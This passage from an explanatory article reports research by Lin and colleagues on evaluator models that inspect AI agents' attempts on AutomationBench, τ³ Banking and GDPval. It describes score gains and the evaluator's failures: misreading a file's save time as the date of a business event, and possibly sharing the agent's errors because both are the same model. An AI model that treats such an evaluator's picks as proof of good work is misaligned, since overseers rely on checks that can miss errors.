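The inspections helped on all three sets. To measure the effect of better judging separately from the quality of the attempts, Lin and colleagues also had the original and improved evaluators choose from the same six AutomationBench attempts. The attempts that the improved evaluator chose passed 4.6 percentage points more often.

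The evidence is more limited for open-ended work. An official check can score the outcomes in AutomationBench and τ³ Banking, and only GDPval consists of documents whose quality is a matter of degree. Inspection raised GDPval scores by just 1.9 points, about as much as results varied between repeated runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, assigned these scores using rubrics and experts' work, so the result also depends on how well it judges documents.

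This kind of evaluator mainly helps with the second of the three conditions, because it can observe things that a fixed check would miss. But it needs many more model calls than a script, and its procedure can change during a task, so it may treat two identical results differently. It also selects the best of several attempts without establishing that the best one is good enough.

An evaluator with better access to evidence can still misread it. In one finance task, the evaluator mistook the time a file was saved for the date of the business event it described, and chose an attempt that failed the official check. Since the agent and the evaluator are the same model, they may well share such misunderstandings. Lin and colleagues also warn that the method needs results it can isolate and inspect, and that it can miss effects that appear only later. An evaluator could click through the sales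 dashboard and recalculate every total without finding out whether the manager understood it.
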